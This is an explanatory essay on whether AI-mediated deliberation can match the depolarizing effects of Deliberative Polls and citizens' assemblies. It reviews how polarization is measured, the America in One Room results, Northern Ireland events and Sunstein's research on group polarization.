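# Can AI-mediated deliberation reproduce the depolarizing effects of structured citizen deliberation?

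## Deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies and how polarization is measured

A deliberative mini-public is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot to resemble the wider population, that meets to discuss a public question with balanced information and neutral moderators. Governments and researchers have convened mini-publics on subjects including electoral reform, abortion and nuclear power. Interest in them comes partly from concern about political polarization, because people from opposing camps often finish the process closer together than they started, whereas ordinary group discussion can leave people more extreme.

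Mini-publics are also small and expensive. Organizers pay for travel, a venue, trained moderators and the participants' time, for a few hundred people at most. Researchers have therefore begun to build software that can moderate a political discussion, mediate it or take part in it at far lower cost. Much of this software is based on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It is unclear whether it can change opinions the way a carefully organized weekend of deliberation does. Finding out requires clear definitions, because "deliberation" and "polarization" each have several meanings.

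### The Deliberative Poll

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, came up with the Deliberative Poll in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organizers have since run more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. The aim is to learn what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and means to consider it properly.

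The organizers of a deliberative poll first survey a random sample of the population, before anyone has seen any material. They then send out a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal. In the procedure that *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes, an advisory committee whose members disagree about the topic checks the briefing for balance and accuracy. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and the organizers assign them at random to small groups. Each group discusses the competing arguments and agrees on questions for a panel of experts who hold different views. The experts answer in plenary sessions, which alternate with the group sessions. At the end, everyone fills in the original questionnaire again in private. The groups don't vote on the proposals or have to agree about them.

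Moderators have a limited role. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) summarizes the one-page guide that Stanford gives them. They should get everyone talking, and talking to each other. They should not give opinions, add outside information, take a show of hands, push for consensus or correct false statements. The briefing and the experts are meant to supply the facts, so moderators never have to rule on who is right.

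Fishkin and his coauthors, who used the format in a 2019 national experiment called America in One Room, keep the questionnaire private so that they can study each person's opinion free of pressure to conform. If the participants reach a consensus, it will show up in their answers without anyone having asked for it.

### How a citizens' assembly differs

A citizens' assembly asks its members to agree on recommendations. They learn about the issue from experts, interest groups and people whom the decision would affect, then weigh the options and write the recommendations together. According to Česnulaitytė's chapter *Models of representative deliberative processes*, in a 2020 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the members finish by voting on the recommendations, usually by majority, and giving the authorities a detailed report, often with a minority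 report attached.

Assemblies also take much longer. By Česnulaitytė's averages, an assembly has 90 members who meet for 18.8 days over 47 weeks, while a Deliberative Poll has 226 participants and lasts 1.6 days. The assembly averages come from only six cases, and organizers also use the name for much shorter events. The OECD moved five so-called assemblies into its "citizens' jury" category for that reason. DemNext's guide *Before the assembly* calls for at least four full days of deliberation.

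Selection "by lot" is not fully random in either format, because nobody has to attend. Assemblies usually use what the OECD calls a civic lottery. The authorities invite a random set of people, often 10,000 to 20,000, and then draw the members from those who volunteer, so that the final group matches the population on traits such as age and region. The group still includes only people who are willing to spend their weekends discussing politics.

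The two formats rest on somewhat different ideas of deliberation. The OECD defines it as weighing evidence and a wide range of perspectives "in pursuit of finding common ground", and distinguishes it from debate (where people try to win), bargaining (where they trade concessions) and dialogue (where they seek understanding but no decision). For Fishkin, deliberation requires weighing competing arguments in civil and diverse company, but not seeking common ground. The difference matters for measuring outcomes because members of a group whose task is to agree will probably look more alike afterwards, and that resemblance alone is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

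### Issue, affective and group polarization

Polarization has no standard definition. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that lists nine definitions. Three meanings matter most for deliberation, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

Issue polarization is the distance between opposing camps' positions on a policy. Surveys in this field typically ask people to rate a proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor), which gives a simple measure:

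party gap = the difference between the two parties' average ratings of one proposal

Suppose that three Democrats and three Republicans rate a proposal before and after discussing it. The numbers are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 8, 9, 10 (mean 9) | 8, 9, 10 (mean 9) |
| Republicans | 2, 3, 4 (mean 3) | 5, 6, 7 (mean 6) |
| Whole group | mean 6, standard deviation 3.11 | mean 7.5, standard deviation 1.71 |

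The party gap halves, from 9 − 3 = 6 to 9 − 6 = 3, even though no Democrat moved, so a narrower gap need not mean that each party moved toward the other. Fishkin and his coauthors also count it as depolarization when the two parties end up on the same side of the midpoint without getting closer. If Republicans went from 4 to 6 while Democrats went from 7 to 9.5, both parties would now favor the proposal, yet the gap would have grown from 3 to 3.5. That is an improvement if the goal is agreement on the direction of policy, but not if the goal is to bring people's views closer together.

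Affective polarization is dislike of the other party's supporters. It can come apart from issue polarization: two neighbors can want the same tax rate and still despise each other's party. The usual instrument is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

thermometer gap = rating of one's own party − rating of the other party

Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50. If those ratings later become 78 and 40, the gap falls by 12 points to 38. Ten of those points come from rating the other party higher and two from rating their own party lower. Because the gap combines both changes, researchers often report the rating of the other party separately.

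Group polarization is a different kind of thing. It has nothing to do with parties as such. It is the movement of a discussion group's average view toward the extreme it already leaned to:

P = S × (group mean after − group mean before)

Here S is +1 if the group's starting mean was above the midpoint of the scale and −1 if it was below. A positive P means the group became more extreme, and a negative P means it moved back toward the middle or past it. The group in the table started at 6, on the "favor" side, so S is +1 and P = 7.5 − 6 = +1.5. In this technical sense, the group polarized during the same discussion that halved its party gap. Both can happen because P measures how the group's mean moved, while the party gap measures the distance between the parties, so reporting only one of them would mislead.

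Enclaves, discussion groups whose members already share a view, are more worrying. Suppose the Democrats and Republicans meet separately, and the Democrats go from 9 to 9.5 while the Republicans go from 3 to 2. For the Democrats, P is +0.5. For the Republicans, S is −1, so P = −1 × (2 − 3) = +1. Both groups have polarized, and this time the gap between the parties has also widened, from 6 to 7.5. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes such drift to a lopsided argument pool (the set of arguments that members hear) and to people adjusting their views to those around them.

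Discussion can also make the members of a group more alike, wherever their average goes. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of members from the group's mean, captures this:

homogenization = standard deviation before − standard deviation after

For the group in the table, that is 3.11 − 1.71 = 1.40. When two parties have equal numbers in a group, the group's variance (the standard deviation squared) equals the average variance within the parties plus a quarter of the squared party gap. In the example, the variance falls from 0.67 + 9 to 0.67 + 2.25. So if the parties move closer together and the spread within each stays the same, the group has to homogenize. An observer can't tell from homogenization in such a group whether people persuaded each other or merely conformed.

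Goyal and his coauthors offer a partial remedy, which they call opinion mixing. It measures whether people change places relative to one another, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of people who keep their order minus the share who swap. In the table everybody keeps their place, so tau is 1. If instead the Republican who began at 2 had ended at 7 and the one who began at 4 had ended at 5, every mean, gap and standard deviation would be the same, but 3 of the 15 pairs would have swapped and tau would be 0.6. Such reshuffling is more consistent with people reconsidering their views than with everyone edging toward the middle. It could also result from people filling in the second form carelessly, which is one of several reasons to have a comparison group.

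### Why a control group is needed

People's survey answers shift even when nothing happens to them between surveys. In two large online Deliberative Polls that Goyal and colleagues analyzed, a control group filled in the questionnaire twice and did nothing else. The variance of its answers rose on only 2 of 71 questions at one event and 1 of 44 at the other. Part of this shift is reversion to the mean, since someone who gives an extreme answer partly by chance will probably give a milder one next time. Even if everybody answered completely at random both times, the correlation between a person's first answer and their later change would be about −0.71, which a reader could mistake for extremists becoming more moderate.

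The standard correction is a difference in differences:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose the party gap among participants falls from 6 to 3 while the gap in the control group falls from 6 to 5.5. The estimated effect is (−3) − (−0.5) = −2.5, and the remaining half point would have happened anyway. The same subtraction works for thermometer gaps and standard deviations. It assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the event. This is plausible under random assignment, but less so when only the participants had agreed to attend a weekend of political discussion.

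### The roles AI can take

An automated moderator manages turns, time and the agenda in a human discussion and leaves the conclusions to the participants. Stanford University's *Online Deliberation Platform* does this in video meetings, using speaking queues and timed agendas. An AI mediator is a language model that reads participants' opinions and drafts statements meant to win their joint support. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that participants in the machine's trials never interacted directly with each other. An AI assistant helps one participant learn about the topic, understand others or put a view into words. A depolarizing chatbot talks with one person, without a human group, to moderate views or reduce hostility.

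An AI delegate deliberates on a person's behalf. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026, *Habermolt*) built a public platform to study the idea. On it, an agent interviews its user and can then submit opinions and rank proposed statements while the user is away. The user can inspect and correct all of this later, whereas the people imitated in a pure simulation of public opinion have no say.

*New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) uses a different division: moderation, translation, summarization, writing assistance and facilitation, all services to citizens who still deliberate themselves. The division into moderator, mediator, assistant, chatbot and delegate shows how much human contact remains. With an automated moderator, people still argue with each other on screen, whereas with a mediator like the Habermas Machine they read a synthesis of what the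 others wrote. With a chatbot there are no other participants, and with a delegate even the person represented may be absent.

### What it would take to reproduce the effect

An AI system reproduces the effects of structured deliberation only if it produces a similar effect on the same measure. A chatbot that makes people feel warmer toward the other party but leaves the party gap unchanged has reproduced only one of the effects. Approval of a jointly drafted statement does not measure depolarization, because people can accept the wording and keep their original positions. The choice of human benchmark also matters, because AI mediation and citizens' assemblies both seek joint support for a text, whereas Deliberative Polls avoid asking for it.

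The effect would also have to hold up against a control group, and the choice of control group determines what the result means. If the control group only answers the surveys, the measured effect includes everything participants did between surveys, including any reading, whereas a control group that reads the same material isolates the effect of the conversation. The effect would also have to last for a similar time. Participants in a Deliberative Poll take the final survey as the event closes, so a chatbot study that measures opinions right after the chat can fairly be compared with that result, but not with one from a follow-up survey months later.

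The hardest requirement is that opinions change because participants weigh arguments, not because they feel pressure. Nobody can observe this directly, but private questionnaires and the ban on shows of hands remove some of the pressure. Results across many groups give a further clue. If conformity caused the changes, the members of each group should converge and move toward whichever extreme was nearer, whereas arguments on the merits could move a group either way. With AI, researchers also need to rule out the possibility that a language model talked everyone into the opinion it expressed. That would narrow the party gap more than in a control group, perhaps lastingly, without participants ever having weighed the other side's case.

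## The case that structured deliberation brings opponents closer

In September 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy at an event called America in One Room. The case that deliberation can bring partisan opponents closer rests largely on this event. By the end, Democrats and Republicans were closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most, and they felt less hostile to each other's parties. Fishkin and colleagues, who analyzed the results, write that some of them were surprising. In Stanford's *Could deliberative democracy depolarize America?*, Fishkin says that reducing polarization was never the purpose of the Deliberative Poll.

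### Why opponents might move closer

There was good reason to expect deliberation to push opponents further apart. Psychologists have found that partisans argue against evidence they dislike and readily accept evidence they like, so a weekend of argument might only have given them practice at doing this. Fishkin and his coauthors respond with the psychologist Ziva Kunda's distinction between reasoning toward a conclusion one already favors and trying to get the answer right. Kunda found that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments to others or think the judgments will have consequences. Participants in a Deliberative Poll have to give their reasons to people who disagree with them, and then agree on questions worth asking a panel of experts. In Dallas, they could also send factual questions to neutral fact checkers during the discussions.

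The second mechanism is a balanced argument pool, which should stop the drift toward extremes that Sunstein describes. The briefing and the experts cover both sides, and the moderators ask for arguments that the briefing left out. This explains why a group wouldn't become more extreme, but not why opponents would move closer together, since somebody who hears equally good arguments for both sides could reasonably keep their opinion. Fishkin and colleagues therefore add the premise that most partisans formed their opinions after hearing only one side, so the arguments that are new to them come from the other side.

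If that premise is right, deliberation should mainly narrow deep partisan divides, and the results fit. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 Dallas proposals that were not extremely polarized. This is weak confirmation, though, because the parties had less distance to close on those proposals.

Another mechanism is the private questionnaire, which is meant to reduce conformity. This is in slight tension with Kunda's findings, since her subjects were careful partly because they expected their judgments to become public. The Deliberative Poll compromises by having participants give reasons in front of others without ever having to announce a verdict. Giving reasons may well be enough to make people careful, but the Dallas event did not test this separately.

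The last mechanism, contact, concerns feelings more than policies. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status, share a goal, cooperate on it and have institutional backing. Fishkin and his coauthors think a Deliberative Poll meets all four conditions. Moderators treat everyone's opinion as worth hearing, and writing questions for the experts gives each group a joint task. In Dallas, people also stayed in the same group of about 13 throughout, so they got to know each other. The organizers minimized references to party politics. Larry Diamond, one of the coauthors, told Stanford that the briefing materials avoided the words "Democrat", "Republican", "Trump" and "Obama".

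### What happened in Dallas

Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the event. A control group of 844 people, who received no briefing and had no organized discussion, answered essentially the same questions at about the same times.

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. To qualify, a proposal had to have at least 15% of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other. Most members of each party who took a position also had to be on the same side as their party's extreme.

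The authors report that the party gap narrowed on 22 of the 26, although their published averages show a smaller gap on 23. They count 19 of the changes as significant. One of these is on rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership (a trade agreement), where the gap fell only from 2.92 to 2.41, which is not statistically significant. They include it because Republicans moved from opposing the agreement to supporting it. After subtracting the control group's very small changes, the authors count 20 significant results.

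Averaged over all 26 proposals, the gap between the parties' participants fell by a little less than a quarter, from about 3.9 points to 3.0. This is a large change for one weekend, but the parties remained far apart. On a few proposals they didn't get closer, and on the Green New Deal, a plan for public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure, the gap grew from 4.59 to 4.98.

Feelings changed too, as the thermometer ratings show.

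| | Before | After | Change | Change among controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' rating of Republicans | 19.49 | 32.56 | +13.07 | −0.69 | +13.76 |
| Democrats' thermometer gap | 52.11 | 41.22 | −10.89 | −0.79 | −10.10 |
| Republicans' rating of Democrats | 20.16 | 34.63 | +14.47 | −0.42 | +14.89 |
| Republicans' thermometer gap | 46.97 | 31.19 | −15.78 | −0.39 | −15.39 |

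Nearly all of this narrowing came from warmer ratings of the other party. Republicans rated their own party about a point lower, while Democrats rated theirs between two and three points higher, which is why the Democrats' gap fell by less. Both sides still gave the other party only about a third of the available points.

### Closer together without meeting in the middle

One of the 26 proposals was to reduce the number of refugees allowed to resettle in the United States.

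| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 3.30 | 2.39 | −0.91 |
| Republicans | 7.05 | 4.72 | −2.33 |
| Party gap | 3.75 | 2.33 | −1.42 |

Both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap closed because Republicans moved further. Republicans went from 65% in favor to 34%. Democrats moved away from the scale's midpoint of 5, from 1.70 points below it to 2.61 points below it. According to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), an entry in an online collection of case studies, the average for all participants dropped from 4.98 to 3.42. Because that average began slightly below the midpoint, the sample as a whole showed group polarization of about 1.6 points.

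The refugee proposal fits a wider pattern. In the averages that Fishkin and colleagues report, no proposal shows both parties moving toward each other by a statistically significant amount. Republicans accounted for most of the narrowing on 17 of the 23 proposals where the gap shrank, and Democrats on the other six. Those six were mostly expensive progressive ideas, such as a wealth tax and free public college. The biggest drop was on "baby bonds", a government-funded savings bond for every newborn. Support fell from 6.82 to 3.51 among Democrats and from 2.68 to 1.35 among Republicans, so the parties moved closer while both became less supportive.

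Whether this result is a success depends on the goal. If the goal is to judge arguments on their merits, both camps need not give ground, since one may have had the weaker case. But the result should not be mistaken for a compromise between the two sides.

### People who started at the ends of the scale

Among participants who began at 0 or 10, the two parties moved closer together on all 26 proposals. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who start at either end of the scale can only move toward the middle. Any change in their answers therefore counts as moderation, whatever caused it.

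Part of the result holds up when compared with the control group. Controls who began at 0 or 10 could also move only inward and were just as likely to do so by accident, yet participants moved inward significantly more on all 26 proposals. The weekend therefore affected people with extreme opinions, though not necessarily by persuading them. An event that left everybody vaguely less certain, or too tired to fill in the last questionnaire carefully, would also produce a larger inward shift than the control group's.

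The sizes of the changes count against general doubt or fatigue as the explanation, since either should have pulled both ends of the scale inward by similar amounts. On the refugee proposal, Republicans who began at 10 fell to 6.49 on average, while Democrats who began at 0 rose only to 0.73. On baby bonds, Democrats who began at 10 fell to 4.56, while Republicans who began at 0 rose only to 0.39. Which end moved more depended on the proposal, as one would expect if people were reacting to what they had heard. They could also have been reacting to the mood of their group, which a private questionnaire makes less likely but doesn't rule out.

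Similar caution applies to a result about feelings. The more extreme answers people had given beforehand, the more they warmed to the other party. Republicans with extreme answers on at least 16 of the 26 proposals rated Democrats at 5 before the event and 29 after it. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that these people had previously been the most isolated from the other side. That may be right, but there were only ten of them, a rating of 5 could hardly fall, and the researchers don't report the equivalent figures for controls.

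### Who came to Dallas

NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, drew the sample from its standing panel of American households and split it at random into two groups. Participedia reports that 2,741 people in the group meant to supply participants completed the first survey. NORC drew up the final list from those willing to take part, and 526 people came, about 19% of the 2,741. In the other group, 1,101 people completed the first survey and 844 the second.

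The random split therefore did not produce two comparable groups at the end. The participants had agreed to travel to Dallas and discuss politics for a weekend, whereas the controls had only agreed to answer questions. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same event, reports that the controls were 11 percentage points more likely to have no education beyond high school and 9 points more likely to own their home. They were also slightly more conservative, by 0.33 points on a ten-point score that combines the 26 polarized proposals.

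Subtracting the controls' change doesn't remove the bias if the people who came were unusually open to persuasion. Before the event, participants and controls gave almost the same answers when asked whether people who strongly disagree with them "have good reasons" or "are thinking clearly", which is some reassurance. But someone can have a low opinion of their opponents' reasoning and still be curious enough to go and listen to it, and the offer of a free weekend in Dallas probably attracted curious people.

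Selection alone is unlikely to have produced the results. The people who came would have had to warm to the other party by 13 or 14 points without deliberating, while the controls didn't warm at all. The more serious problem is that the results are good evidence about people who will accept such an invitation but weak evidence about people who won't. A cleaner comparison would assign people at random after they had agreed to take part. Esterling, Neblo and Jewell (2025) did this with several hundred constituents of two US senators, who discussed immigration publicly, thought about it alone or only received information.

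The controls in Dallas only answered surveys, so the comparison also can't show which of the four mechanisms was responsible. The changes in policy opinions had largely faded ten months later.

### Did the event push people to the left?

Republicans moved toward the Democrats' position on all five polarized immigration proposals, while on four of them Democrats moved further in the direction they already favored. A critic could reasonably ask whether the pool of arguments was as balanced as the organizers intended.

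Fishkin and colleagues describe one way the deliberation might not have been balanced. All the participants were registered voters, so none were undocumented immigrants, but many had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and talked about them. An advisory committee can balance a briefing booklet, but it can't control which side has the more moving stories. It is hard to think of an equally personal story in favor of admitting fewer refugees that a typical participant would have had ready. It is debatable whether this counts as bias, since learning how a policy affects people is part of what deliberation is for, and Republicans may have heard few such stories before.

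There is less reason to suspect the moderators. More than 90% of participants, and more than 90% of Republicans, strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Opinions also moved in both directions. On a combined score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues found that participants moved 1.17 points to the left on immigration and 1.00 on foreign policy, but 0.53 to the right on the economy. Even after the shift on immigration, 74% of participants, including 69% of Democrats, wanted to make employers check workers' eligibility electronically, according to Participedia.

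As the parties got closer, however, the participants' overall average moved left, from 4.14 to 3.87. It began on the liberal side of the midpoint in all five policy areas and moved further left in four of them. The shift is small, but it is in the direction that Sunstein's theory of group polarization predicts.

The result of one event could be a coincidence. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, pooled 21 Deliberative Polls, covering 372 small groups and 2,601 group-issue pairs. The group's average moved toward the nearer extreme, as conformity would predict, in only 45% of cases, and it typically moved slightly toward the middle (0.022 on a 0 to 1 scale). Group members' views became more alike in about 60% of cases, but again only slightly. Luskin and his coauthors, who include Fishkin, partly credit the absence of votes and consensus-seeking and the random assignment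 of people to groups.

One would expect a result close to half if groups followed the arguments wherever they led, but also if their answers changed at random. The analysis covers the movement of whole groups, so it can't show whether opposing camps within them came closer. It does make it unlikely that Deliberative Polls routinely push groups to extremes.

### Northern Ireland and the citizens' assemblies

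Northern Ireland is a harder test than the United States because its communities recently fought a civil conflict. In January 2007 a random sample of parents from the Omagh area met for a one-day Deliberative Poll on the future of local schools. *Deliberative Polling® on Education Policy in Omagh, Northern Ireland*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes it as the first such poll in a deeply divided society. Catholics and Protestants had little contact at school, and according to Participedia, Protestants made up 1% of pupils at Catholic schools that year. *Deliberating across Deep Divides* (Luskin, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2014) found that each community came to see the other as more trustworthy and more open to reason. This is closer to affective polarization than to issue polarization, though it isn't a thermometer rating, and it doesn't show that the two communities came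 to agree about schools.

Pow and Garry, in *What Happens When Mini-Publics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place?*, compared two later events in Belfast. In 2018, a citizens' assembly of 75 people discussed social care for older people over two weekends. In 2019, a one-day forum of 49 people discussed whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland, the question that divides its two communities. More than 90% of participants at each event agreed that they could express their opinions and that the discussion was respectful. The researchers had expected the discussion at the forum to be worse, but participants there agreed with these statements more strongly.

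At the assembly on social care, 63% said their views had changed, whereas at the constitutional forum 55% said theirs had not. But people are poor judges of whether their own views have changed. When Pow and Garry compared answers from before and after each event, opinions seemed to have changed more often at the constitutional forum, though the questions weren't fully comparable between the two. Neither comparison measures the distance between unionists and nationalists. The forum was poorly suited to measuring it, since only 14% of its members, or about seven people, were nationalists. The organizers had set quotas for religious background but not for political identity.

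The Belfast events are evidence that people can discuss a bitter question politely, but they aren't evidence of depolarization. Results from other divided places are mixed. Pow and Garry cite a Belgian study in which deliberation improved attitudes between groups even on polarizing issues, as well as research that found more polarization and prejudice after deliberation.

The Irish citizens' assemblies are probably the best known outside the field. Their subjects included same-sex marriage and abortion, as *Perception of the Legitimacy of Citizens' Assemblies in Deeply Divided Places* (2021) notes, and people often cite them as proof that deliberation can resolve a divisive issue. Studies of mini-publics, including one of the Irish assembly, have found that members change their opinions, but opinions can change without opponents getting closer. A majority vote for a recommendation doesn't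 show convergence either. It could mean that one camp persuaded the other, or that the undecided members picked a side while the committed ones stayed where they were. Researchers would need to survey each camp before and after deliberation to tell which happened, as Fishkin and his coauthors did in Dallas.

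## The case that group discussion drives people to extremes

Most people discuss politics with friends, colleagues and others who broadly agree with them, without a balanced briefing first. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), Cass Sunstein argues that this sort of discussion usually makes people more extreme, in their individual opinions as well as in the group's position. For example, people who oppose the minimum wage become more opposed to it, and people who worry about global warming end up demanding severe measures.

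The claim is strong because it doesn't depend on who is right. If a group's starting point determines where it ends up, two groups can discuss the same question in good faith, move in opposite directions and each believe they have thought it through. Sunstein asks why, in that case, anyone should expect deliberation to improve people's opinions.

The first evidence came from studies of risky decisions, as Sunstein (2000) recounts in *Deliberative Trouble?*. James Stoner gave groups of male management students a series of risky choices. Twelve of the 13 groups took more risk than their members had chosen alone, and the members' private opinions shifted too. Other problems, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain, made groups more cautious. In both cases groups moved further in the direction their members already favored, and those that leaned furthest at the start moved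 most. Psychologists later found the same pattern in political opinions. After discussion, for example, French citizens became more critical of American economic aid, and moderately feminist women became more strongly feminist.

### How sensible people talk each other into extremes

Sunstein's first mechanism is the lopsided argument pool. Suppose there are 12 equally good arguments about a proposed power station, six for and six against. A person's support is the number of arguments they know in favor minus the number they know against.

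| Group of six | Each member before | Arguments the group knows between them | Each member after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lean in favor | 3 for, 1 against: +2 | 6 for, 2 against | +4 |
| Three lean each way | +2 or −2 | 6 for, 6 against | 0 |

In the first group, everyone starts at +2, but they don't all know the same arguments. After they share them, everyone knows all six arguments in favor and only two against, so the whole group moves to +4. Nobody bullied anyone or misjudged an argument, but the group now strongly supports the project even though the full set of arguments for and against it is balanced. In the second group, the same process brings opponents together.

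If the six supporters in the example had all known the same three arguments in favor and the same one against, they would have learned nothing from discussion and stayed at +2. This fits a finding Sunstein reports from groups split between two opposing camps. The camps converged most on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom is, and least on familiar public controversies such as capital punishment, where people had presumably heard the arguments before.

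A careful member of the first group would have noticed that a room full of supporters was bound to produce mostly supporting arguments, and would have given them less weight. In *Extremism and Social Learning*, Glaeser and Sunstein (2009) accept that groups can become more extreme through perfectly rational updating, but they think people are usually "Credulous Bayesians", who update on what they hear without allowing enough for what is unusual about the group they heard it from.

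The second mechanism, social comparison, does not depend on arguments. Sunstein's *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* (2002) gives the example of someone who believes they support gun control more strongly than most people. In a group of strong supporters, they find that the others support it even more strongly, and they may shift to keep up. This raises the group's average, because members below it move up while those above it have no reason to come down. Simple conformity would instead bring everyone to the existing average.

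Some evidence suggests that this is a separate mechanism. People who learned each other's positions on risky choices without discussing them shifted about half as far as people who did discuss them. Sunstein admits that this isn't conclusive, since other people's positions are also information about what might be true. He adds that agreement makes people more confident, and that confident people tend to take more extreme positions.

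Sunstein expects a group with some dissenters to polarize too if its members lean one way on average, though less than a like-minded group would. He expects a group to move toward the middle only if it has no overall lean or is split evenly between camps that are willing to listen.

### Boulder and Colorado Springs

Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested the law of group polarization on 63 citizens of Colorado. Some came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. They met in groups with people from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

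The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions within the groups became more alike, so the discussions might well have looked like a success to their members, but the division between the two cities grew significantly.

*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that anonymous statements of opinion also became more extreme and more alike, which suggests that people were not just telling their group what it wanted to hear. A private questionnaire, one of the Deliberative Poll's main safeguards against conformity, is therefore not enough by itself to stop a like-minded group from polarizing.

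The experiment was small and deliberately grouped people who already agreed. It is good evidence about like-minded groups, but it can't show what the same people would have done in groups with mixed views.

Mock juries are closer to groups with mixed opinions. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 of them, with over 3,000 members in total. Each juror privately chose an amount of damages before the jury deliberated, and juries systematically awarded more than their median juror had chosen. According to Sunstein, 27% of juries awarded at least as much as their most severe member had initially wanted. The size of the shift depended on the median juror and was unaffected by how widely the jurors' initial opinions varied.

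Low awards went up as well as high ones, which doesn't quite fit the law of group polarization. Schkade and his coauthors attribute the increase to a "rhetorical asymmetry" in which arguments for a higher award, such as the need to send a company a signal, are more persuasive in this setting than arguments for a lower one. The personal stories about undocumented relatives in Dallas may have given one side a similar advantage.

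Magdalena Wojcieszak studied structured, moderated, face-to-face deliberations in Poland about the rights of sexual minorities, so her findings are harder to dismiss as the result of badly organized discussion. Participants with extreme views became more extreme, and those who perceived disagreement became more willing to take political action. The research was quasi-experimental, so it can't isolate the effect of deliberation as cleanly as random assignment would. It is still evidence against assuming that a moderator and some exposure to the other side will soften committed people's views. But committed people evidently don't always react the same way. In Dallas, participants who began at the ends of the scale moved toward the middle more than the controls did.

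### What 21 Deliberative Polls show

The largest test is Luskin and colleagues' analysis of 21 Deliberative Polls. Eleven took place in the United States, five in Britain and the rest elsewhere. Five of the 21 were online. The researchers start from the idea that discussion can change opinions in two ways.

They call the first "social dynamics". People seek approval and avoid disagreement, and they listen more to some members than to others. So besides making groups more uniform and more extreme, social dynamics should move them toward the opinions of their socially advantaged members, which the researchers call domination:

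D = R × (group mean after − group mean before)

Here R is +1 if the advantaged members' starting average was above the whole group's and −1 if it was below. A positive D means the group moved in the direction of its advantaged members.

The second way is "weighing the merits", in which people consider the arguments with an open mind. Luskin and his coauthors argue that this could make a group either more or less extreme, depending on what was wrong with its opinions beforehand. A partisan who has heard only one side may move toward the middle, while someone who answered 5 out of 10 because they had never thought about the question may move away from it for good reasons. On this view, group polarization isn't always a distortion. They guess that the two kinds of error are about equally common, so weighing the merits should produce each outcome about half the time.

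The results, with opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

| Outcome | Share of the 2,601 group-issue pairs | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Became more uniform | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Became more extreme | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Moved toward advantaged members | 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the type of advantage | −0.015 to +0.008 |

These averages are tiny. If two people at opposite ends of a group of 20 with widely spread opinions each moved a tenth of the scale inward, the standard deviation would fall by 0.015, which is more than it fell in the average group. An average shift of −0.022 is slightly smaller than the shift produced by five of the 20 people moving a tenth of the scale toward the middle.

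Participants did change their opinions, but the changes didn't consistently make groups more extreme. An individual's answer changed by 0.203 on average, about a fifth of the scale, and the average opinion of a whole sample moved by 0.092 per issue. The second figure is better evidence that opinions moved systematically, because random changes would mostly cancel out across the 270 or so people in a typical poll.

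The 2,601 cases are not fully independent, because they cover only 139 issues, and groups at the same event read the same briefing and heard the same experts. The prediction of "about half" is also uncertain because it depends on the guess about the two kinds of error.

### Do advantaged members get their way?

The concern about domination comes partly from research on juries, which found that men and better-educated jurors speak more. Critics of deliberation such as the philosophers Nancy Fraser and Iris Marion Young argue that asking people to talk as equals doesn't make them equals. Sunstein shares some of this concern. He thinks enclaves are dangerous but sometimes necessary, because people with low status often stay quiet in mixed groups and may need a place to work out their views among themselves.

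In the 21 polls, Luskin and his coauthors counted men, people with more education and people with higher incomes as advantaged. Groups moved toward the views of each of these slightly less than half the time. Advantaged and disadvantaged members tended to move toward each other, with the advantaged moving slightly further. But this measure tracks only opinions, not who spoke most.

Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, also analyzed transcripts, from five American Deliberative Polls with 1,474 participants in 99 groups. She found no significant difference between men and women in speaking time or in the number of words or statements. In the discussions of health care and education, nonwhite participants spoke for 20 minutes on average and white participants for 13. People who talked more had no more influence on others' opinions.

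On average across the five polls, 51.5% of groups moved toward the opinion of their male members and 54.2% toward that of their better-educated members. Both averages are close to the 50% expected by chance, but in one poll 71.4% of groups moved toward the better-educated. The direction of movement alone is not enough to tell whether the better-educated members dominated those groups or knew more about the subject.

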